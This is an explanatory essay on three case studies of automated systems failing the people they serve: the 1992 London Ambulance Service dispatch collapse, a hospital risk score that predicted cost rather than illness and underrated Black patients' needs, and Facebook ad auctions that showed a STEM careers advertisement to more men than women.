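The London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system broke down twice within ten days in the autumn of 1992. On 26 and 27 October the software kept running, but some callers waited hours for an ambulance. On 4 November the software crashed but caused little disruption. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which was responsible for the service, asked three outsiders to investigate: the head of South Yorkshire's ambulance service, a computer auditor, and a former chief conciliator in industrial disputes. Their findings appear in the authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

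### What managers wanted

The service had about 300 emergency ambulances and received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. National standards required ambulances to reach 95 percent of emergency callers within 14 minutes, including up to three minutes for dispatch. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told MPs that London met the 14-minute limit for only 64 percent of calls, compared with 97.4 percent in Greater Manchester (Hansard, 1992).

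London's control room staff used paper forms to dispatch ambulances. A call taker wrote the details on a form, looked up the location in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for one of London's three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance, using a box of notes on each vehicle and whatever the radio operator had heard from the crews. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or asked the radio operator to call the crew. The process was slow and depended on people's memories.

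Managers wanted a computer to do nearly all of the dispatching, which was more automation than any other emergency service in Britain had attempted. Equipment in each ambulance would report its position by radio, and the crew would press buttons on a terminal to report each stage of a job. When a call came in, the software would propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes (the 14 minutes allowed, minus three for dispatch), the call taker could accept the proposal and send the job straight to the crew's terminal. Only harder cases would go to a human allocator. In simple cases, an ambulance might be on its way within a minute.

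Managers also wanted the computer to decide which ambulance would answer a call. Crews and stations had often made that choice themselves, a practice managers thought outmoded and expected an impartial computer to end. The crews had little say in this, partly because their unions were at first reluctant to take part. The inquiry team called managers "misguided or naive" for believing that a computer could change people's working habits by itself. Trist had similarly criticised engineers for designing the work around the machinery.

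The chief executive set a deadline of 8 January 1992, less than a year after the service finished its specification. Consultants had advised that even an off-the-shelf system would take 19 months. Most of the interested suppliers raised concerns about the date, but the service told them it was not negotiable. The winning bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next one that met the requirements. It included only £35,000 for the dispatch software, which was to come from Systems Options, a small firm that had never built anything similar. The inquiry team believed that no software house could have delivered a workable system in the time available. Systems Options missed the deadline, and the service spent the first nine months of 1992 bringing in the system piece by piece.

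### The same software in a different control room

Many problems appeared during these months. Radio channels became overloaded at shift changes. An error in a formula made the system lose track of every 53rd vehicle, and the software sometimes failed to find the nearest free ambulance. By 26 October staff had filed 1,513 problem reports, of which 81 were still open. The service rated two of the open problems as so serious that the system would not work in operation until they were fixed.

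Staff had coped because they did not rely on the computer alone. Calls appeared on paper as well as on screen. Each division had an allocator working with a radio operator and a dispatcher, who could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override the computer's bad proposals.

At seven in the morning on 26 October, the service ended this arrangement. Staff no longer had paper records or boxes of notes to fall back on. Managers had rearranged the control room, and allocators no longer worked beside the radio operators. Allocators could use only the ambulances that the computer proposed, and some call takers could now send ambulances themselves. The service also merged its three divisions, which had limited how far a mistake could spread, into a single London-wide pool.

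According to the inquiry team, the software worked the same way on 26 October as it had before. On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to its half-manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. The software was therefore tolerable under the old working arrangements both before and after the collapse, which is unusually good evidence that the new arrangements set the collapse off. It isn't conclusive, because the service also put more call takers on each shift afterwards. Managers had changed at least eight things at once, so nobody can say how much each of them mattered.

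### How the delays reinforced each other

The software could choose well only if it had correct data on where every ambulance was and what its crew was doing. Suppose a crew leaves a patient at a hospital and presses the button for "available" in a spot without radio coverage. The message doesn't arrive, so the software still lists the ambulance as busy and sends one from further away to a caller near the hospital. Under the old arrangement, the allocator might have heard from the radio operator that the nearer ambulance was free. On 26 October the allocator sat away from the radio operator, had no paper record, and had to use the computer's choice.

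Few calls came in at first, and staff could deal with such mistakes. As the day got busier, mistakes accumulated faster than people could correct them. The inquiry team traced several loops by which the delays then made themselves worse:

- When information was missing or contradictory, the software put an "exception message" in a queue for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the software. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them.
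- The more ambulances the software wrongly treated as unavailable, the further away it had to search, and longer distances took it longer to calculate. An allocator who selected an ambulance also locked it, so nobody else could send it while the allocator tried to reach the crew.
- If a crew had not reported every stage of a job in the right order, the software put the call back on the waiting list, even though an ambulance had already gone. The longer list slowed the software further.
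- Crews arrived late, and sometimes several ambulances went to the same incident. The public took out their anger on the crews, who may then have been less careful about pressing the buttons in sequence, or have taken a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen. Either made the computer's information worse.
- People whose ambulance had not come rang again. There were too few call takers, so everyone waited longer for an answer, including people with new emergencies.

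At the worst point on 26 October, callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer. Managers said that the two days had been exceptionally busy, and Bottomley told MPs on 28 October about a "dramatic increase in calls". But the service carried fewer patients on each of those days than on an average day that October. After the inquiry team allowed for the unusual number of repeat calls, the total was only 6 percent above average. The extra calls were mostly a result of the breakdown, but managers had mistaken them for its cause. When the inquiry team reported in February 1993, Bottomley conceded that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

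Two attempts to relieve the pressure also had side-effects. At one stage staff cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the software, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Radio conversations had been interfering with data messages, so on 26 October staff were told to keep them to a minimum. More of the computer's messages then reached the crews, but many were wrong, and the control room and crews could not correct them without talking to each other. A manager who looked only at the number of successful data messages would have thought things were improving.

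### Two breakdowns of one system

The inquiry team concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense". It was sometimes unacceptably slow, but it kept running and, overall, did what it was designed to do. However, Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from what people intend a system to do. By that definition the system failed, because many ambulances did not arrive in time, and the main fault was in the specification, which assumed that crews with patients to look after would supply near-perfect information in a city full of radio black spots.

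"Did not fail in a technical sense" also slightly overstates how well the software worked. The team itself listed errors in allocating ambulances, unrecognised duplicate calls and frozen screens. But the team attributed most of the wrong allocations to incorrect information, so fixing these bugs would probably not have prevented the collapse.

The crash of 4 November fits the engineers' chain from fault to failure much better. About three weeks earlier, a programmer at Systems Options had accidentally left in code that reserved a little of the file server's memory every time an ambulance went out and never released it. The fault was the code, the error was the shrinking memory, and the failure came shortly after two in the morning, when the system slowed down and then locked up. Staff restarted their machines, as the suppliers had taught them, but it didn't help. They listened to the tapes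 of recent calls to make sure none was missing, and went back to pen and paper. Few calls were coming in at that hour, so little harm was done.

A second server should have taken over, and it failed to do so partly because of how the service had run the project. Systems Options had set up this fallback for the paperless system, but by November the control room was using printers again. The service had first added them in January as a stopgap, to have something to show on the original deadline, and nobody had tested what would happen to the printing arrangement if the server failed. The inquiry team thought the fallback might well have worked if the server had crashed on 26 October.

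More careful programming would have prevented the crash of 4 November but not the far more harmful collapse of 26 October. To prevent the collapse, the designers would have had to write software that could cope with missing information, or the managers would have had to leave staff able to correct it. Cherns's principle that people should control a variance close to where it arises supports the second remedy. The memory leak was already in the software on 26 October, but the inquiry team did not find that it contributed to the collapse.

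The collapse was unintended but foreseeable. Some of the unsuccessful bidders had doubted that the radio network could carry the load. In a March 1992 report, the service's systems manager wrote that it was essential to test the network at full volume, but the inquiry team found no evidence that anyone acted on this, and the report never reached the board. An internal memo had scheduled the review of the radio network for after the full system was in operation. In September, Nigel Spearing, an MP, told the board's chairman that introducing new rosters and the computer system together would be gambling with Londoners' lives. Of Merton's five causes of unanticipated consequences, the best fit is wanting an immediate result too much to consider other consequences. The inquiry team thought a "fear of failure" in the service may have blinded managers to fundamental problems.

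### Whether the crews were to blame

Managers instead constantly blamed the system's problems on crews who misused it on purpose, and ministers repeated the claim. Less than a month before the collapse, a junior health minister, Tom Sackville, wrote to Spearing that the problem was "behavioural rather than technical" and lay with crews who did not report their status. Spearing read the letter out in a later debate (Hansard, 1993). On 28 October Bottomley told MPs that crews had to understand that the computer would only work if they pressed the buttons at the right moment.

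The inquiry team found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse. It found circumstantial evidence that some crews had damaged the location equipment or tried to confuse the system by not reporting their status, and thought a small amount of this probably happened. But it judged that this was probably no greater a problem than poor radio transmission, and at most one of many causes. The company that supplied the location equipment said it had met no more resistance in London than elsewhere.

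There were also many innocent reasons for a missing or wrong status. A crew might forget to press the status button while treating a badly injured patient, or give up after several attempts to send a message. The ambulance's terminal could show a different status from the control room's screens. The computer's records did not show whether an error was deliberate, so anyone who relied on them alone could easily suspect crews of sabotage they had not committed.

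Even if there was some sabotage, it doesn't excuse the design. Managers knew industrial relations were bad, and they chose a system that depended on the full cooperation of the people they were in dispute with. In February 1993 Bottomley herself told MPs that the system "requires perfect use throughout". No ambulance service can expect perfect use, even from willing crews.

### Whether anyone died

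Union leaders said that up to 20 people had died because of the collapse. The inquiry team replied that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991 and had not blamed it for a death in any of them. The team recommended that every newspaper and broadcaster that had reported the alleged deaths make this clear. Bottomley repeated the finding in Parliament and called the claims "irresponsible scaremongering". According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, two cases were still outstanding.

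The coroners' findings count against the union's figure, which had little evidence behind it, but they don't show that the delays were harmless. A coroner examines one death at a time, and it is often impossible to say whether a particular person with a heart attack would have lived if the ambulance had come half an hour sooner. Delays can therefore cause extra deaths without anyone being able to tell which ones. Estimating the number would require comparing the survival of patients on those two days with that of similar patients on other days, which the inquiry team did not attempt. Even that comparison would have a low baseline, because ambulances were delayed on other days too. Spearing had compiled a list from local newspapers of more than 40 delays associated with deaths between January 1992 and the collapse, though he told MPs that he did not know whether the delays had caused the deaths.

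### The replacement

The inquiry team still recommended a computerised system, but wanted the service to build it in stages over up to four years. Computers would first help staff take calls, and would later give human allocators reliable information about vehicles. The software would suggest which ambulance to send only once everyone trusted that information, and call takers would be the last to gain the power to send one.

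Progress was slow. McGrath's *The Golden Circle*, based on interviews and observation at the service between 1998 and 2001, describes how control-room staff briefly kept the call-taking part of the computer system because they liked it, then gave it up because the printing was unreliable. They could not simply return to the old manual method because managers had removed the conveyor belts, so the service had to employ people to run slips of paper across the room. In June 1994, when dispatch was entirely manual, an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A public inquiry under William Wells blamed weak management, badly distributed staff and the almost complete lack of modern technology.

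The replacement went live in January and February 1996. It handled only call-taking, with an electronic gazetteer instead of the map book, and people still chose which ambulance to send. The service developed it in-house, and control-room staff tried out prototypes and asked for changes. One of them recalled their surprise when the changes were made.

Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, found that the second project corrected nearly everything that had gone wrong in the first. Managers moved only as fast as users accepted the system, tested it thoroughly and introduced it in simple steps. McGrath reports, however, that managers deliberately excluded the ambulance crews and did not tell them when the system would start, although the 1993 inquiry team had wanted crews to share ownership of any new system.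 Managers could probably exclude them because a system for taking calls does not depend on crews pressing buttons.

The service's performance improved a great deal, but not all of the improvement can be due to the new system. The figures for 1990 to 1992 come from the union, the one for February 1993 from Sackville, and the later ones from McGrath.

| Period | Calls reached within 14 minutes | How the control room worked |
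| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 76% | On paper |
| 1991 | 66% | On paper |
| 1992, without October | 58% | Partly by computer for most of the year |
| February 1993 | 65% | On paper |
| 1995 | 74% | On paper |
| Last quarter of 1996 | 91% | Computer for taking calls |

The decline began before the 1992 system went live, and about half of the later recovery came before its replacement was introduced. The government had also given the service an extra £14.8 million for 1994–95, enough for 120 vehicles and 240 staff, according to Hansard (1994). Still, the rise of 17 percentage points within about a year of the new system's arrival was large, and it happened while demand was growing. Enfield Independent's *Ambulances on the fast track* put the growth in emergency calls at 4.4 percent for 1996/97. The newspaper also reported that the service had since reached 95 percent, but the national rules for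 measuring response times had changed by then, so that figure may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The computers continued to fail occasionally. Digital Health's *London Ambulance computer crashes nine times* (2006) describes a fortnight in which staff repeatedly had to write down calls by hand and alert crews by radio. They did so again for nearly two hours on a busy Saturday night in March 2009. According to Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009), the service denied newspaper claims that as many as 25 patients had waited up to an hour for help. In June 2011 the service tried to switch to a new system called CommandPoint, but the control room had to use paper until technicians restored the old one. Managers then ran three live tests with real emergency calls before trying again at three in the morning on 28 March 2012, according to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint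 live* (2012). The dispatch system failed again in the early hours of New Year's Day 2017, and staff used contingency plans that London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes as comprehensive and multi-layered.

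## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

In many American hospitals, software helps decide which patients get a place in a programme of extra care. Patients who are left out may never learn that a selection took place, so complaints are little guide to whether the software selects well. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) instead compared one hospital's risk scores with its patients' medical records. They found that the score accurately predicted cost, as its developer intended, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

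### What the score was for

In "high-risk care management" programmes, dedicated nurses coordinate treatment for people with complex health needs, and clinics reserve extra appointments for them. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers want to offer places to the people who would benefit most. Estimating benefit is hard because it requires predicting how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software that predicts needs from past records. According to industry estimates from the time, such tools assessed roughly 200 million Americans a year.

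The paper does not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro. Optum, a division of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group, sells it to hospitals. The software calculated a patient's risk score for the following year from a year of insurance claims, with the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not their race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. For a score above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

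Software that learns from past data needs a target (also called a label), which is the quantity it learns to predict. Insurance records don't record future health needs, so the developer chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy, like the blacklist in the call filter. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a reasonable choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, sicker people generally cost more, and insurers record costs carefully. Most of the industry had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

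### Equally ill patients with different bills

A patient's spending depends on how ill they are and how much treatment they get. Suppose every chronic illness costs $3,000 a year to treat in full. Anna has three such illnesses and gets full treatment. Beth has the same three, but she works shifts and lives far from the clinic, so she gets only 60 percent of the treatment she needs. Carol has five such illnesses and the same difficulties as Beth, so she also gets only 60 percent. If nothing changes from one year to the next, software can predict their spending perfectly.

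| | Chronic illnesses | Share of needed treatment received | Spending last year | Predicted spending | Spending next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 3 | 100% | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Beth | 3 | 60% | $5,400 | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Carol | 5 | 60% | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

A programme that admits everyone with predicted spending above $8,000 will admit Anna and leave out Beth, who is just as ill. It will also admit Carol, who has the same score as Anna but two more illnesses. Predicting cost better could not help Beth, because the prediction is already correct. If members of one racial group are more likely to have Beth's difficulties, they will on average be sicker than other people with the same score, even though the software has no information about race.

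Similarly, care for Black patients at the hospital cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the patients had the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains part of the difference, since poorer patients may lack transport, child care or time off work. They also cite evidence that many Black patients distrust the health system and that doctors perceive Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. It is unknown how much each factor contributed at this hospital, but the score would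 have had the same problem regardless of the cause.

### The audit

Most researchers who study commercial algorithms can only probe them from outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital's scores, the data that went into them, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their audit.

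The study covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The researchers tested the score's calibration, which means that they took patients with the same score and asked whether the outcome was the same, on average, for both groups. In symbols, the condition is

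E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

where *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome, and E stands for the average. The answer depends on which outcome one puts in for *Y*.

The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The differences were only 3 and 4 percent, so anyone who tested the software against its specification would have found almost nothing wrong.

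Measured by health, the gap between Black and White patients with the same score was large. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs, which measure how severe an illness is, also differed. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, differences of that size imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 percent respectively. These percentages are extrapolations, not counts of deaths at the hospital.

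If Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, and the score puts people with equal costs together, then Black patients must be sicker than White patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would preserve this bias.

A simpler audit that compared only enrolment shares and average scores could have led to the wrong conclusion that the software favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients'. But they also had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so one would expect them to have a much larger share of the places.

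To estimate how many more, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Although this is the study's most quoted result, it is not a forecast of what better software would do, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital choosing in advance can't know.

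### Retraining on other targets

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data, all in the same way and without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

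| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting its own target, but none was bad at predicting the others. A developer who looked only at the first three columns could have defended any of them. The Black share, in the last column, varies far more and nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The choice of target therefore greatly affected who got help, even though the usual measures of accuracy showed little sign of it.

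The aim of saving money does not justify the original score's use of total costs. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have predicted avoidable costs, which would have selected 50% more Black patients than predicting total costs (middle row).

A developer could also compare prediction targets before using a score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure of how readily an algorithm can learn from each group's data. The measure differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when high risk was defined by total cost, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero when high risk was defined by active chronic conditions.

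### What the doctors did with the score

The score did not determine most decisions by itself, because doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Optum made this point in its defence. Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) quotes the company's phrase "just one of many data elements" and an analyst who asked whether the tool or its use was at fault.

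Obermeyer and colleagues checked how much the other elements helped. The programme enrolled 1.3 percent of the sample, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. When the researchers simulated choosing patients at random within each score level, keeping the actual enrolment rates, 18.3 percent of the resulting group was Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent, and choosing them by predicted health without using the cost score at all would have raised it to 29.2 percent.

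The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, since the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients also had 3.3 percent of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for the lottery's patients. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient used and whether their insurance had been continuous, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement. They do show that the choice of target still caused harm with doctors in the process.

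### The developer's response

After their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a repair together. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method, but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the target had changed, this is good evidence that it caused most of the problem. The result does not show that hospitals received a better product. The researchers described the repair as a first step and hoped that the manufacturer would include improvements in a future version.

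According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), Optum publicly called the study's conclusion "misleading", although its own analysis had agreed with it. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

That statement was true, but the hospital's purpose was to find people with complex health needs. By Avižienis and colleagues' definition, the score was therefore failing some of the patients it was meant to serve, and the fault was in the specification. UnitedHealth would have a stronger case that the hospital's purpose was the hospital's own responsibility if everyone had understood the product to predict spending. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, Obermeyer (2024) complained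 that many developers of cost predictors claim to predict "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer wants public health programmes to refuse to pay for algorithms described in this way.

The developer and the hospital both seem partly responsible. The developer chose what the score would predict, and a hospital that buys a score can hardly redesign it. But the hospital had the medical records that revealed the problem, and it could have compared them with the scores without access to the developer's code.

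On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In their letter, they called the results unacceptable and unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

### Why leaving out race did not help

Optum's software never used race as an input, so removing race, a common proposal for preventing racial bias, could not have fixed it. The other inputs reflected the difference in care, because a patient who sees fewer specialists has lower past costs and perhaps fewer recorded diagnoses.

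Adding race as an input would not have helped much either. Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, so race would have added little to a prediction of cost. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment (2021)* quotes a playbook in which Obermeyer and colleagues say that race and postal codes may improve the prediction if the target is right, but that an algorithm whose target is a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs are.

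More data can even make an algorithm less accurate about the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input makes an algorithm worse at predicting its proxy but better at predicting the true outcome. Roughly, an input should be left out if, among people who are alike in every other input, it is positively associated with one of the two and negatively associated with the other.

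Suppose two patients each cost $9,000 last year, but one lives next to the hospital and the other lives two hours away. If people who live nearby seek more treatment for the same illness, the distant patient is probably sicker. But the nearby patient is likely to cost more next year, because last year's costs were partly due to chance and living nearby will continue to encourage visits. Adding addresses to the data would then make the score better at predicting cost but worse at predicting illness.

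The effect also appears in the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The preprint of the same work, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink (2023)*, compares a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict cost. The simple model identified more of the high-need patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. So a developer who can't change the target may do better with less data, although deciding what to leave out requires some idea of why the proxy differs from the need.

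### Whether illness is a better target

Hospitals don't observe illness directly either, so replacing cost with illness can also introduce bias. A count of chronic conditions relies largely on diagnoses, which people get by seeing doctors. In a diabetes example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms (2023)*, an algorithm trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of having the disease in every racial group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies (2025)* also lists underdiagnosis as one way medical data can be biased against people who have trouble getting care.

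The objection is sound, but it strengthens the 2019 finding. Black patients at the hospital made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so more of their illnesses probably went unrecorded. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the study measured, and an algorithm trained on recorded conditions would still have underestimated Black patients' needs, though by less than one trained on cost. Laboratory results are a useful check because they depend less on a doctor's impression, but they exist only when someone has ordered the test.

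Even a perfect measure of illness would not test the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra nursing. Some may be too ill for it to make much difference. Obermeyer and colleagues adopted this assumption. Testing it would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some of the places at random.

The score may also have made the disparity worse over time. *Beyond Model Interpretability (2024)* describes a cycle in which low spending is treated as low need, which keeps care inadequate. This is plausible because patients without extra care may go on having low costs, which feed into the next year's score. The effect was probably weak at this hospital because the programme enrolled so few people, and the researchers ran several checks that ruled out a large effect on the health measures they used. Most of the disparity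 came from the wider health system, and the software carried it into the choice of who received extra help.

### Similar scores and the rules in 2025 and 2026

The problem extended beyond one hospital or company. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same kind of bias in models they trained on a nationally representative American survey. In February 2024 Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but gave no number. Obermeyer added that cost-based scores are likely to disadvantage anyone who has trouble getting care, including poorer and rural patients of any race.

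In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a synthetic version of the 2019 data, which imitates the hospital's confidential records. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and detected no error overall. They then grouped patients who were similar in the characteristics that predict illness. The score underestimated illness in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest, so the errors cancelled out on average.

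Black patients were over-represented in the third of patients whom the score underestimated, so this error affected them more often than White patients. Within that third, the error also differed between Black and White patients, so correcting the score for very sick patients in general would remove only part of the disparity. Because the data are synthetic, the sizes of these errors are less certain than the pattern.

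KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race as an input. This change would not have affected Impact Pro, which did not use race.

Outsiders often still cannot examine such systems. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, patients, clinicians and regulators too often can't see how an AI system works or why it led to a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026). Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that US federal requirements are becoming narrower, and gives health-system leaders, who decide what to buy, a checklist for auditing products before purchase and sample contract clauses to use with vendors.

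## Job advertisements shown to more men than women

Obermeyer and colleagues could audit a risk score because they had the hospital's records. Outsiders have no such records of who sees which advertisement on Facebook, so Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement and studied the figures that Facebook gives advertisers.

The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its advertisement read "Information about STEM careers" and had a picture representing those fields. The website ran it in 191 countries, asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over, and at first offered at most 20 cents per click. Once more than 5,000 people in a country had seen the advertisement, the website paused that country's campaign at the end of the day. In 29 countries, mostly richer ones, the audience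 was still too small after a week, so the website raised its offer to as much as 60 cents.

Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, so men got 28 percent more showings. The difference was 15 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 45 percent among those aged 35 to 44. Women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more often than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was even wider.

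### Lower interest, sexism or price

Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men, with 0.167 percent of showings to women leading to a click, against 0.131 percent for men. This suggests that Facebook's software was not responding to a lack of interest among women. Women were also easy to reach on Facebook, since the company's own data showed that they used it more actively than men.

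Another possibility is that the software had learned from societies where women rarely get such jobs. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' schooling and equal treatment. The gap in the number of people reached was not significantly smaller in countries that scored well. This evidence is weaker than the click rates because the equality index covered only 42 of the countries, and the researchers counted those with missing data as low scorers. A comparison between countries would also miss the bias if Facebook used the same biased predictions everywhere.

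Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is that advertising to women cost more. Facebook's suggested bids averaged about 5 cents more per click for women than for men. The difference was roughly 10 to 12 cents for ages 25 to 44, the ages at which women missed the most showings. Data from an online shop suggest why other advertisers would pay more to reach women. Women who clicked on the shop's advertisements were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping basket.

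### How the auction skews an audience

Facebook sells each advertising slot in an automatic auction that takes place as somebody uses the site. The software finds every advertisement whose audience includes that person, calculates a "total value" for each, and shows the one with the highest. The formula is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

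Suppose the careers website bids 20 cents per click in ten auctions, five to show its ad to men and five to show it to women. One in ten men and one in eight women would click, though real click rates are far lower. The example ignores the quality score and assumes that the winner pays just enough to beat the best rival.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the careers advertisement | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
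| Value of the best rival in each auction, in cents | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 | 1.2, 1.8, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 |
| Auctions the website wins | 4 | 2 |
| Average price per click | 12 cents | 12 cents |

The website's job advertisement reaches twice as many men as women, even though it appeals more to women and nobody told the software to prefer men. Shops outbid the website for the chance to advertise to most of the women, so software that buys clicks wherever they are cheap will buy mostly men's clicks.

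The last row matters because the website in the real test paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12.1 cents. These equal prices don't rule out the price explanation, because the website paid only for the auctions it won, and its bid limit kept it from winning the expensive ones. If the website in the example raised its bid to 30 cents, it would win all ten auctions and reach men and women equally.

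For women looking for careers, this is an externality of the shops' bidding. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would not have helped a regulator foresee it, because the code would probably have looked like a reasonable attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

Lambrecht and Tucker got similar results in smaller American tests on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, women received about 15 percent of the showings, but men there were also more likely to click, so price may not be the whole explanation. The researchers call their evidence on rival bids suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not observe the auctions.

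### What the software predicts from a picture

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and keeping everything else the same. The share of men among the people who saw it fell from more than 55 percent with the lowest budgets to less than 45 percent with the highest. This fits the example above, in which a higher bid reaches people whom other advertisers also want.

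They then ran advertisements at the same time with the same budget and target audience, changing only the content. Both advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition could not explain a difference in who saw them. The audience reached was over 75 percent men for a bodybuilding advertisement and over 90 percent women for a cosmetics one. The picture in the advertisement accounted for most of the difference.

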